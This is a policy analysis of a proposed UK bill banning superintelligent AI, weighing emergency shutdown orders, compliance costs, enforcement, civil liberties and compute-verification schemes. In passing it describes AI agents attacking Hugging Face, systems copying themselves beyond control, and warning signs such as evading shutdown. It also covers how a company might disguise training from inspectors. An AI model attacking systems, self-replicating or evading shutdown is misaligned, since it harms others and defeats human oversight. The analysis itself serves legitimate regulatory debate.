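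After the pause, the new department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or put out of operation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Disconnection is often the most useful, because it can stop an attack without destroying the system that investigators need to examine. Clause 29 does not mention disconnection but would also allow it.

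The American bill has a lower maximum prison sentence than the UK bill (20 years rather than life) but is harsher on companies. It includes what its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. A rich company could survive a fine of 10% of its turnover but not dissolution, though dissolution would also punish employees and customers who had done nothing wrong. Some individuals could instead face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, which seems a sensible penalty for a manager who is dangerous only in that job.

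The bill remains in committee, and Los Angeles Times reporting in September gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The European Union already has an enforceable power to restrict AI models, but it concerns their sale. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks the same fine as one that withholds information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, less than a third of what the UK bill would allow for its main offences.

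Losing access to European customers is a serious threat to a company that wants to sell its model. That threat would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them.

### Acting before harm, and the harm an order can do

The best argument for an emergency direction is that some failures cannot be reversed. If a system copies itself onto thousands of computers around the world, a later order to its developer cannot stop the copies. Proving a breach also takes months, far longer than the three days that the attack on Hugging Face took.

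AI companies have accepted that stopping may be necessary. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta and OpenAI said last year that they would halt development if they could not operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. But under these promises each company still judges the danger of its own technology, and it could lose customers to competitors if it stops. An order to halt would take the decision away from the people who have the most to lose from stopping.

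Stopping a laboratory is expensive. If 10,000 chips cost £2 an hour each, leaving them idle for six months costs about £87 million, not counting salaries and lost sales. If an uncontrolled system would cause £1 trillion of damage, then on these figures an order to halt work would be worth giving even if it had only a one in 11,000 chance of preventing that damage.

A minister who relied on this calculation could justify closing almost any large laboratory, because nobody can tell a risk of one in 11,000 from one in a million. Clause 29 is more demanding, because it requires a reasonable belief that a particular system has a skill that poses, or is close to posing, a material risk. The strength of that safeguard depends on the evidence the minister has to produce. The standard of "approaching" a dangerous level is especially loose when models improve as quickly as they do now.

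Orders can also hurt people other than the developer. If a hospital used the model to look for faults in its network, a sudden shutdown could leave the network exposed. Clause 29 requires the Home Secretary to consider the effect on the recipient's lawful activities, but does not mention the recipient's customers. She could often avoid harming them by stopping further training and letting existing services continue, but not if the danger came from the version the hospital was using. The clause should require her to consider users as well.

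A less obvious danger is that companies would test less. If a high score on a hacking test could lead to a laboratory being closed, its managers would have a reason not to run the test. Clause 8 strengthens that reason, because ignoring a test result counts towards recklessness, and a company that has not run a test has no result to ignore. Official testing would reduce the problem, but inspectors cannot examine every model. A duty to carry out specified tests at fixed points in training would work better, because skipping a test would then be a breach.

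A badly planned shutdown could also destroy evidence. Agents may hold part of a plan in temporary memory, which is lost when the power is cut. The Home Secretary could send a preservation notice at the same time, but the company might need an hour to copy everything, and that delay could matter during an attack. Disconnecting the machines from the internet first would usually give the company time to make the copies. Clause 34 requires the government to rehearse its emergency plans every six months, and it could use these rehearsals to practise disconnecting, copying and then shutting down with the companies that would have to do it.

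Many of these objections are weaker against a short order than a long one. The bill could allow an initial direction of 72 hours on limited evidence and require a fuller assessment before any extension. On 20 July, the Home Secretary might have known only that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked another company. That would have justified isolating them for three days while officials found out more, but hardly a six-month halt to training.

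## The administrative burden on firms and on the state

Few companies would receive an order to stop work, but many would have to keep records, monitor their customers or take precautions. The bill sets most of the Home Secretary's deadlines and leaves her to set those for companies, so she would have plenty of routine work too.

| Who | Duty | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Designated suppliers of compute | Keep a customer register | Continuously |
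| Designated suppliers of compute | File returns | At intervals the Home Secretary sets |
| All suppliers of compute | Report suspected offences | Whenever a suspicion arises |
| Anyone developing an AI system | Take the clause 13 precautions | Throughout development |
| Home Secretary | Review the register of designated suppliers | At least once a year |
| Home Secretary | Review the precautionary assessment | At least every six months |
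| Home Secretary | Review the emergency plans | At least once a year |
| Home Secretary | Rehearse the emergency plans | At least every six months |
| Home Secretary | Convene ministers from other countries | At least once every half-year |
| Home Secretary | Report to Parliament on international risks | Once a year |

The Home Secretary must carry out at least nine tasks a year, not counting inspections. One of them, rehearsing the emergency plans, may never fall due. Clause 34 counts the six months between rehearsals from when the first plans "are published", but it requires her only to lay a summary before Parliament and show the full plans to the Intelligence and Security Committee. A court would probably treat laying the summary as publication, but the draft sets no deadline for laying it.

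A university can be both a supplier and a developer. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer with 5,448 AI chips, and the Home Secretary would probably have to consider it early because of its share of the country's compute. The register would add little work for Bristol, since researchers already describe their projects when they apply for time on the machine. A university department that trains its own small models would find it harder to comply with clause 13, because it is unlikely to employ anyone to handle such rules.

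### What compliance would cost

A backbencher's bill does not need a government impact assessment, so the nearest official figures come from other countries' rules. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies training the largest models, or owning the largest groups of chips, report to it every quarter. It expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each, which is roughly two months of one person's time.

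The department's earlier proposal on cloud customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was more demanding because it included identity checks. According to MeriTalk, the department accepted that this would impose costs on at least some providers and asked them what checks they already made.

European estimates vary widely. A 2021 study for the European Commission found that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Commission itself put the cost of complying at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimates differ partly because many companies already have a quality system, and building one from nothing costs far more. These estimates concern products such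 as software for screening job applicants, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of limiting precursor skills.

Suppose each employee costs £100,000 a year with overheads, or about £60 an hour. A large cloud provider that has 50,000 chips and does not develop AI itself would need one to three people for a year to adapt its billing system, and two to ten people to look out for suspicious customers. Its returns would take between 333 and 999 hours a year.

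A small laboratory has twelve employees, eight of whom do research with AI agents. At the low end, one person spends three months setting up the precautions and three months a year running them. At the high end, the laboratory's costs match the highest European figures. To stay outside clause 14, each researcher also spends half an hour to two hours a day approving the agents' plans.

| Cost | Large provider | Small laboratory |
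|---|---|---|
| Setting up | £100,000–£300,000 | £25,000–£285,000 |
| Returns, per year | £20,000–£60,000 | None |
| Looking for suspicious customers, per year | £200,000–£1 million | None |
| Running the precautions, per year | None | £25,000–£60,000 |
| Approving agents' plans, per year | None | £50,000–£200,000 |
| Total in the first year | £320,000–£1.36 million | £100,000–£545,000 |

If the provider rents out 70% of its chips at £2 an hour, it earns about £613 million a year, so the first year's costs are between 0.05% and 0.22% of its income. The laboratory's costs are between 8% and 45% of its £1.2 million wage bill. The staffing numbers are guesses, so the table is more useful for comparing the two businesses than for predicting what either would pay.

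Paperwork accounts for little of the cost. Most of the provider's compliance spending goes on judging customers, and much of the laboratory's goes on approving plans. Both amounts depend on how courts and officials interpret "suspects" and "material stage". The table leaves out the income a company loses when the law forbids a product. For a leading developer that had to stop automating its research, that loss could far exceed the total in the table.

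### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have had to report suspected money laundering for decades. The National Crime Agency received about 860,000 such reports in the year to March 2023, mostly from banks. Nobody knows exactly what share of them helps an investigation, partly because a report can become useful years later when the same name turns up in another case. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of reports across the Union, which then included Britain. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, studied a sample of British reports in 2019 and judged that roughly one in seven did not show even a suspicion.

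Unequal penalties explain much of this. Bank employees who fail to report a suspicion can go to prison for up to five years, while a needless report takes a little staff time. If the fines for not reporting are high enough, banks report almost everything and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter, a problem the economist Előd Takáts called "crying wolf".

The bill appears to avoid this mistake, because a supplier that fails to report faces only a proportionate civil penalty. But under clause 22, an individual who participates in activities that contribute to someone else's offence is treated as having committed that offence too. A cloud manager who suspected a customer of automating AI research and kept supplying it with chips could therefore face life imprisonment. A sensible lawyer would advise the manager to report the customer and probably to cut it off.

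The usefulness of the reports would depend largely on the number of customers. Suppose 1,000 organisations rent AI chips in Britain and five of them are breaking the law. If suppliers report 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent, the Home Secretary receives four useful reports and about 50 useless ones. If suppliers have 100,000 customers, because they count everyone who rents a single chip for an afternoon, and the same five are guilty, the Home Secretary receives four useful reports and about 5,000 useless ones. If each report took a day to check, this would occupy 23 officials all year.

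Suppliers of compute might find it harder than banks to keep the false reports down to 5%. Banks can learn what a launderer's account looks like from thousands of convictions, but suppliers have no convictions for developing superintelligence to learn from. The most obvious warning sign, a customer using thousands of chips for months, also describes an ordinary AI company. Requiring reports only on customers above a certain size would remove most of the useless reports. It would also remove reports about small users, but they are the least likely to be close to developing ASI.

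Some suppliers would also have to report to two authorities. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which also covers data centres, requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro. If a customer's AI agents broke into another company's systems, the data centre might have to report the incident under that bill and its suspicions about the customer under clause 12, which sets no time limit. A single form with a common deadline would save work and avoid disputes about which report came first.

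### The proportionality duty and small developers

The executive order behind the American cloud proposal directed the Commerce Department to avoid placing an "undue burden" on providers and to write rules that let it exempt some of them (Federal Register (2024)). Clause 12 of the bill contains neither protection. The Home Secretary can exempt a small supplier from the register and returns by not designating it, but she cannot exempt it from reporting suspicions.

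Clause 13(8) gives developers more protection by requiring the burden on each of them to be proportionate to the risk that their work will "produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill. This test is flawed because it is based on how likely an improvement is rather than how dangerous the improved system would be.

Suppose a university class trains a tiny model to solve hacking puzzles. The model starts with no skill, so the class is almost certain to improve it, even though free models online are far better. A leading developer is training a general model that may or may not become better at hacking, but would be the most dangerous in the world if it did. Under the wording of clause 13(8), the class poses the greater risk because its model is more likely to improve, so it could face the heavier burden. A court might decide that "degree of risk" includes the seriousness of the result,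 but the clause would be clearer if it said so.

It also ignores what the developer can afford. A cost of £300,000 is trivial for a company with a £1 billion payroll but could close the small laboratory in the example. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended exempting low-resource developers at first, because the government lacked the means to supervise such a widespread technology and the restrictions would hold back innovation by smaller companies.

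That recommendation has become riskier since 2024. A company with twelve employees can now download an open-weight model that is months behind the best, and a little further training may improve its most dangerous skills. An exemption based on the system would work better than one based on the company. The regulations could exempt any developer whose finished system is no better at a precursor skill than models anyone can download. The university class would easily qualify, and so would the laboratory until one of its systems surpassed those models, though it would have to test its systems to find out.

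Clause 13(8) could still help a small developer in court. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), the House of Lords held that a defendant can argue in a criminal trial that the rule he broke was unlawful. A developer could likewise argue that the regulations imposed a disproportionate burden on it. But few small companies would break a rule and risk prosecution to test that argument.

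### Whether the state has the people

Money would probably not be the main obstacle. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the yearly budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, one-eighth of AISI's. This implies that AISI receives about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million. The autumn Budget added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, this would increase AISI's yearly funding by about two-thirds.

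Inspections would need few people. If teams of six spent three weeks at each of eight leading developers twice a year, the work would take 288 weeks of staff time, or six to seven full-time inspectors. Even sixty officials to handle inspections, returns and reports, at £90,000 each, would cost £5.4 million a year, about a tenth of AISI's budget.

Finding the right six or seven people is harder. They would have to recognise a training method that a company had disguised, and the people best able to do that can earn several times a civil servant's salary from the companies they would inspect. AISI pays more than most of the civil service, and in 2025 it advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. It had more than 100 technical staff that year, enough to spare a few inspectors, but inspections would need its most experienced people, who also build its tests. Models are passing those tests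 so quickly that AISI can hardly let these staff stop building new ones.

The bill provides no money to carry out its provisions. In the House of Commons, a bill that requires significant new public spending needs a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. Companies could pay instead, as large online services now do for Ofcom's work, and the Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to safety testing. But the draft contains no power to charge fees.

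The government also depends on some of the companies it might have to inspect. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will provide a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A Home Secretary considering an order against OpenAI would know that another part of the government was relying on the company's help, though the credits do not give either company a say over enforcement.

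### Should a testing institute enforce the law?

Sobel thinks AISI should be the regulator. In LabourList he described it as "well positioned" for the role because of its technical expertise. The Tony Blair Institute disagrees, arguing that enforcement would damage AISI's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that AISI should continue its scientific work at arm's length from ministers, but leaves open who should regulate.

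The dispute is mainly about access. AISI sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them. Burnham's announcement in November presented AISI's evaluations as an offer of expertise to support the companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If AISI's staff could also start a prosecution, a company's lawyers would read every message before it went to them, and engineers would be slower to mention anything odd that happened in a test.

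The bill's inspection powers would make AISI less dependent on the goodwill of companies in London. But most of the leading models are made in California, where those powers would probably not apply, so AISI would still need the goodwill of companies there. If it became an enforcer, it could gain compulsory access to a few models and lose some of its voluntary access to the rest. This is a strong reason to keep enforcement separate from the work that relies on voluntary access.

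In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch already finds out why aircraft crash without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. Pilots can speak to investigators more freely because the law restricts the use of their statements in court. A similar rule could prevent prosecutors from using what a company had told AISI voluntarily, unless the company had lied. The draft has no such rule, as clause 37 restricts only information that officials obtain by using their powers under the bill.

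The Home Secretary would then need a different enforcer. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Its staff would already have experience of preserving evidence and tracing agents, which suits emergency work, but routine laboratory inspections require different skills. Clause 25 allows anyone the Home Secretary engages to test a system during an inspection, so the unit could borrow AISI's evaluators, although borrowing them often would bring back the problem of trust.

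Clause 31 would let the Home Secretary delegate only the enforcement functions in Part 4 of the bill to an enforcer. She would keep the duties in Part 3, so suppliers would send their returns and report their suspicions to the Home Office, while the inspectors who needed this information worked elsewhere. Clause 31 would let her arrange for the Home Office and the enforcer to share information, but they would not do so automatically.

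The Home Secretary also remains responsible for writing the precautions, although most of the government's relevant experts work outside the Home Office. They could advise her without any formal delegation. Courts have long accepted that officials in a minister's own department can take decisions in the minister's name, but AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not the Home Office. It is also unclear whether a unit inside another minister's department counts as a "public authority" that the Home Secretary can designate. Making AISI a separate legal body, as the Tony Blair Institute recommended for other reasons, would settle that question.

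### Three months to prepare

Clause 40 brings the whole Act into force three months after royal assent, which could be three months before the self-reporting and whistle-blowing rules and the first emergency plans are ready. How much this gap matters depends on when the Home Secretary specifies the precursors in regulations, which the draft leaves open. Clauses 12 to 14 have no practical effect until she does. If she had specified none by the first day, only the bans on ASI systems themselves would apply, and companies would have little to do.

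If the minister specified all the precautions by the first day, a laboratory might learn exactly what they were only three weeks before it became a crime to ignore them, because ministers by convention lay regulations of this kind at least 21 days before they take effect. The American cloud proposal would have given providers a year to develop a system for identifying customers, according to Mondaq.

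ControlAI could fairly reply that a year is too long. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that a model can complete grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with about 1.6-fold in three months. But the duties do not all have to start together. The bans and inspections could begin after three months, with the self-reporting scheme already in place, and suppliers could have a year to build their registers. During that year, the Home Secretary could use preservation notices to make the largest suppliers keep their existing billing records, which contain much of the information that the registers would hold.

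### Growth and relocation

The government's priority is economic growth. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026) reports that in July a minister told the Lords the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" to help Britain benefit from AI. Industry wants much the same. Julian David, head of the technology trade association techUK, welcomed the autumn package because it would help British AI firms "grow here, not abroad".

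This does not mean that companies reject all oversight. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) records that the association had asked for more funding for AISI. However, AISI tests models by agreement, and supporting that is very different from supporting an institute that can enter an office without warning.

Legal uncertainty would probably drive away more investment than the running costs. An investor can budget for £100,000 of compliance work at a start-up, but not for the chance that a court will rule its main product criminal. A company building research agents would have an obvious reason to choose Paris over London.

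The bill's territorial limit makes leaving Britain more attractive, since a developer that moved its research to France could still sell its models to British customers. Caputo and colleagues suggested that a British law should also apply to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. That would remove much of the advantage of moving, but Britain would have to enforce its law against companies with no staff or property in the country.

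The bill's supporters reply that it would affect few companies. ControlAI, in a campaign statement quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, describes specialised AI for science and medicine as good for growth. Sobel argued in LabourList that targeting the most powerful systems would let such tools thrive. Caputo and colleagues add that rules for the leading developers could help smaller businesses, which could build on advanced models without worrying about their safety.

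The draft supports this reply only in part. The Home Secretary would probably designate few suppliers of compute, and few companies work on anything close to an ASI system. But clause 13 applies to everyone who develops an AI system, and clause 14 sets no minimum size. Whether small companies avoided the burden would depend mainly on regulations that nobody has written yet. An investor would have to trust the present Home Secretary and her successors to write them narrowly.

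Counting companies can also understate the job losses. If ten laboratories with twelve employees each left the country, Britain would lose 120 jobs. Google DeepMind employs thousands of people, many of them in London, and relocating even part of its research would move far more jobs abroad. ControlAI would accept the loss of any work that really led towards superintelligence, since the bill is meant to stop it. But if the same researchers continued that work in California, Britain would lose the jobs and the right to inspect the research without reducing the danger.

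## Civil liberties: privacy, search, research and legal certainty

Besides its cost, one reason to oppose the bill is that it would interfere with rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998. Judges must interpret other statutes consistently with those rights as far as the wording allows. Where it does not, a senior court can declare the statute incompatible with the Convention, but the statute stays in force unless Parliament or a minister changes it.

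Ministers who introduce a government bill must tell Parliament whether they think it is compatible with the Convention. Sobel is not a minister, so nobody has had to do this for his bill. He chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that examines government bills for compatibility, according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026). Six days after he introduced the bill, the committee recommended banning the development of very powerful AI systems. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that the ban would cover artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as well as superintelligence, so it would go further than the bill. But the committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on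 discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI, and the committee's support for a ban does not mean that it endorses the powers in Sobel's bill.

### What the customer registers reveal

If a newspaper rented 200 chips to search a leaked archive, and a drug company rented 2,000 to look for Alzheimer's treatments, each would appear in its supplier's register under clause 12. The Home Secretary could see the entries without suspecting anyone or giving a reason. Almost none of the customers would have anything to do with superintelligence. Critics can therefore argue that the state would gather commercial and journalistic secrets from thousands of innocent people to watch a few large developers.

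The draft lets officials use the information only for work under the Act. Clause 12(12) applies this rule to customer data, and clause 37 applies it to everything they obtain under Parts 3 and 4. An official who found the newspaper's entry could not use it to find out who had leaked the archive. Read literally, the rule would even stop an official who found evidence of a planned murder from telling the police. Ofcom can share what it learns for criminal investigations in general, so ControlAI chose a stricter limit than it needed to.

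The limit is weaker than it looks. Both clauses control how officials use information, but not how long they keep it or which officials may see it, and the bill does not make misuse an offence. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 also allows anyone to give information to the intelligence services for their work, whatever other restrictions apply. MI5 could argue that this overrides clause 37. A court might decide that the newer Act prevails, but the bill should specify which one does.

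Customer information could also leave the country. Clause 35 lets the Home Secretary share her annual international report, including its restricted annex, with the government of any state. Sharing must be necessary and proportionate, and she may share personal data only if that is lawful. But her duty to forbid the recipient from passing the information on applies only "so far as practicable", and clause 37 would not bind a foreign government. Since the report must cover the use of compute around the world, an annex could easily name British customers.

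The European Court of Human Rights expects safeguards from the moment a state collects information. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), a civil-liberties group and others challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications. The court found a breach of Article 8, which protects private life, the home and correspondence, partly because a minister had authorised the interception without independent approval. Collecting a list of companies that rent chips is much less intrusive than intercepting people's messages, so the court would demand less of clause 12. But it would probably still ask why the Home Secretary needs the newspaper's entry at all.

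Replacing the names with codes would not fully solve this. Mondaq reports that the Joint Committee warned that AI makes it easier to identify people from apparently anonymous data, especially when someone combines datasets. For example, an official who knew that only one newspaper had rented 200 chips that month could identify it from a coded record of the rental.

### Checking computing work without seeing it

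Technical methods could let officials check some claims while seeing less confidential information. The simplest finds the total of figures that their owners keep secret. Suppose three suppliers provide a developer with 3,000, 2,500 and 1,500 chips, and the Home Secretary wants only the total. Each supplier splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then reports the sum of the numbers it holds, and the three sums add up to 7,000.

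| Supplier | Number held by A | Number held by B | Number held by C | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | −400 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| B | 1,200 | 3,100 | −1,800 | 2,500 |
| C | −700 | 600 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 3,300 | 2,300 | 7,000 |

The Home Secretary sees only 1,400, 3,300 and 2,300, which add up to 7,000. She learns that the developer is large but not who supplies it. No supplier learns another's figure, although two of them could work out the third's if they shared their information. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to measure pay gaps without disclosing their staff's salaries, so the technique is ready to use. The suppliers would need a common way to identify each customer, such as a company number, and would have to report honestly.

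Officials can also check what the chips were doing. If a company claims that a data centre only runs finished chatbots, it can keep an encrypted log of all the work and give officials a hash of the log every hour, so that it cannot rewrite the log later. Officials choose moments at random, and a machine that both sides trust repeats the work logged at those moments and reports only whether the results match. If the company had disguised training as chatbot use for 5% of the time, 60 checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false entry, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. If it had done so for 1% of the time, officials would need about 300 checks for the same chance.

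Researchers have proposed such schemes and tested parts of them, but regulators can't yet rely on them. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so the checking machine has to tolerate small differences, and someone might use that tolerance to hide cheating. Officials also need to know that the log covers every chip.

The trusted machine could use confidential computing, which cloud companies already sell, to hide the company's model from officials and the officials' questions from the company. However, in October 2025 researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and can steal the secret keys that prove the machine is genuine. This type of attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company under inspection has, so officials would have to guard or seal the equipment.

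A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for trusted hardware. It proves mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. A developer could use one to prove that the model with a particular hash had scored below a limit on a test. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo proved a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Training is far harder to prove. Another team needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with only 10 million parameters, and at that speed 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

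These methods are suited to checking claims about amounts of compute and, eventually, test scores. They cannot show why a team ran an experiment or whether a person approved it, so officials investigating an accelerant would still need to read documents and question staff.

### Entry, answers and legal advice

Inspectors acting under clause 25 do not need a judge's approval, and anyone who refuses to answer their questions without a reasonable excuse could go to prison. The inspectors need only "have regard" to protecting legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's advice. Since offences under the Bill carry sentences of up to life in prison, critics can argue that the draft allows a criminal investigation without the protections that suspects normally have.

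*Société Colas Est v France* (2002) supports them on powers of entry. In 1985 French competition inspectors raided 56 firms at once and took several thousand documents, which the law then allowed without a judge's permission. Three road-building companies complained, and the Strasbourg court held that Article 8 can protect business premises as well as private homes. It accepted that states may interfere more with businesses, but found that French law had put too few limits on the inspectors.

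An inspection without prior approval can still be lawful. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), about an inspection of a bakery company, the court considered whether a judge could properly review the inspection afterwards, and found a breach because no judge had done so. A company in Britain could seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether officials acted lawfully, and clause 25 does not let inspectors force a door. A short visit to check a customer register would therefore probably be lawful. Copying a laboratory's entire research archive without suspicion would be much closer to the French raids.

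The rules on compulsory answers are clearer. Ernest Saunders ran the brewing company Guinness during a takeover in 1986. Government inspectors questioned him about it, and he faced up to two years in prison if he refused to answer. Prosecutors later spent three days reading his answers to a jury, which convicted him. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the Strasbourg court held that this use of his answers breached his right to a fair trial under Article 6. It rejected the government's argument that the public interest in prosecuting complex fraud justified using compelled answers to convict him.

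Suppose an inspector asks a researcher to name whoever approved the training method her agents used in March, and she admits that nobody did. Her answer would be strong evidence of an offence under clause 14. After *Saunders*, a judge would almost certainly refuse to let prosecutors use it against her. But the draft contains no rule excluding it, so she has to choose between risking prison for silence and trusting a judge to exclude her answer.

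*Saunders* does not protect material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents or blood samples. The agents' logs would therefore be admissible. An AI system's behaviour in a test would probably count as independent material too, though no court has decided this. Officials also have to know roughly what they are looking for. In *De Légé v Netherlands* (2022), the court allowed tax officials to demand bank records they knew existed, but distinguished this from a fishing expedition.

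English law strongly protects legal advice. In *R (Morgan Grenfell) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2002), the House of Lords held that a general power to demand documents did not cover privileged ones, because Parliament had not clearly removed that protection. A court would probably read clause 25 the same way, but the words "have regard" could suggest that Parliament had considered privilege and chosen to weaken it. This risk matters in practice because an AI company is likely to keep its lawyers' advice on whether a project is legal on the same servers as the project plans.

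Supporters of the bill can reply that other regulators, such as health and safety inspectors, often enter businesses without a warrant. However, the draft lacks two protections found in the Health and Safety at Work Act, which prevents prosecutors from using a person's compulsory answers against them and lets people withhold privileged documents.

The Home Office's code of practice on powers of entry, made under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, is also stricter than clause 25. Under the code, inspectors should usually give at least 48 hours' notice, unless this would defeat the purpose of the visit. An AI company could delete a great deal in 48 hours, so the Home Secretary would have a good reason to skip the notice when she suspected an offence. She would have less reason to skip it for a routine visit to a cloud company, particularly if she had already sent the company a preservation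 notice.

### Freedom to research and publish

British law rarely defines a crime by a scientific goal. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans developing germs as weapons but allows scientists to work on the same germs for peaceful purposes. Clause 14 has no such exception. Scientists make progress by sharing methods, and many cannot tell whether a method will help to automate AI research. Critics can therefore argue that clause 14 would make scientists keep quiet even about lawful work.

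Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, including academic work. Governments can restrict it for national security, but the restriction must be clear in law and no wider than necessary. Three cases test clause 14 against that standard.

A researcher might publish a paper on a better way to train language models after approving each experiment herself. Clause 14 would not apply directly, because the paper is not an attempt to automate research. But if a company then used the method in a prohibited project, clause 22 could make her liable too, provided she was "partly responsible" for the company's offence. To defend herself, she would have to show that she could not reasonably have known that her work "might" contribute to an offence. That would be difficult, because anyone who publishes a useful paper on AI training knows that it might. A court would probably look for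 a closer connection before convicting her, but her university's lawyers might still advise her not to publish.

Another researcher releases software that lets an AI agent plan and run its own experiments, but never uses it himself. His legal position is much weaker, because the software enables AI systems to do AI research, which is the objective that clause 6 describes. He could argue that the code is expression. An American appeal court accepted that argument in *Junger v Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to put encryption programs online. In *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v Sweden* (2013), the Strasbourg court accepted that Article 10 covered running The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, but still allowed Sweden to punish its founders. Article 10 would probably require a British court to consider whether a conviction was necessary, but it would not guarantee an acquittal.

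In the third case, a university team wants to measure how close AI systems are to doing AI research unaided. It gives an agent chips and a research problem, leaves it alone for two days and publishes the result. Ministers need that information to enforce the bill, but producing it means letting an AI system do AI research without approval. Clause 14 would probably cover the team even if it said it was only measuring an ability. The clause would probably also cover a company that buys an agent and gives it chips to use.

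In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti, answers objections of this kind by distinguishing superintelligence from AI in general, which he considers vital for science. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control and that could outcompete humanity. Few researchers would object to a ban limited to such systems. But the second researcher could go to prison under clause 14 without working on anything close to them, so Miotti's answer supports the bill's aim better than it supports this clause.

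Other laws have dealt with dangerous publications more carefully. The Export Control Act 2002 stops ministers from restricting ordinary scientific communication, or publication to the general public, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than needed. Governments can also require licences for particular papers. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he published experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. He received the licence and published, but challenged the requirement in court.

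In the United States, Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) treats restrictions on owning or using computers as a threat to property and free expression. It lets the state restrict the use of computers for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has promoted a similar text.

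Clause 12 might survive the Montana test, because it requires records but leaves customers free to use the chips. Clause 14 would be harder to defend against a challenge from someone with a single chip. But the Montana Act protects only lawful purposes, so a later law criminalising automated AI research might remove that protection. British law has no right to compute. The nearest equivalent is the Convention's protection of possessions, which allows governments to control the use of property in the public interest and would be much easier for the Home Secretary to satisfy than the Montana test.

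### Knowing in advance what is a crime

Article 7 of the Convention requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee what conduct they forbid. Mondaq notes that the bill defines superintelligence by its outcomes, and a developer may not discover what a model can do until after training it. Critics can therefore argue that developers may not know beforehand whether their work is a crime.

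British law already has an offence with a similar structure. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers almost any substance that can affect a person's mental state when they consume it, because chemists kept inventing new drugs faster than ministers could ban them. ControlAI faces the same problem with new AI designs. But the 2016 Act lists exceptions, including alcohol, caffeine and approved scientific research, and prosecutors can call an expert to explain what a substance does. Even so, the Court of Appeal had to decide in 2017 whether dealers selling laughing gas could rely on the exception for medicines.

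The alternative is to list specific features, which gives more certainty but makes the law easier to avoid. The United States banned many "assault weapons" from 1994 to 2004 by naming certain models and listing features such as bayonet mounts. Gun makers knew exactly what the law prohibited, so they removed the listed features and sold rifles that were nearly as dangerous.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines the two approaches. Its definition of superintelligence refers to outcomes, but the bill also covers systems with certain warning signs. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists these as recursive self-improvement, evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of weapons of mass destruction. The Standard reports a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which gives developers at least one number to rely on.

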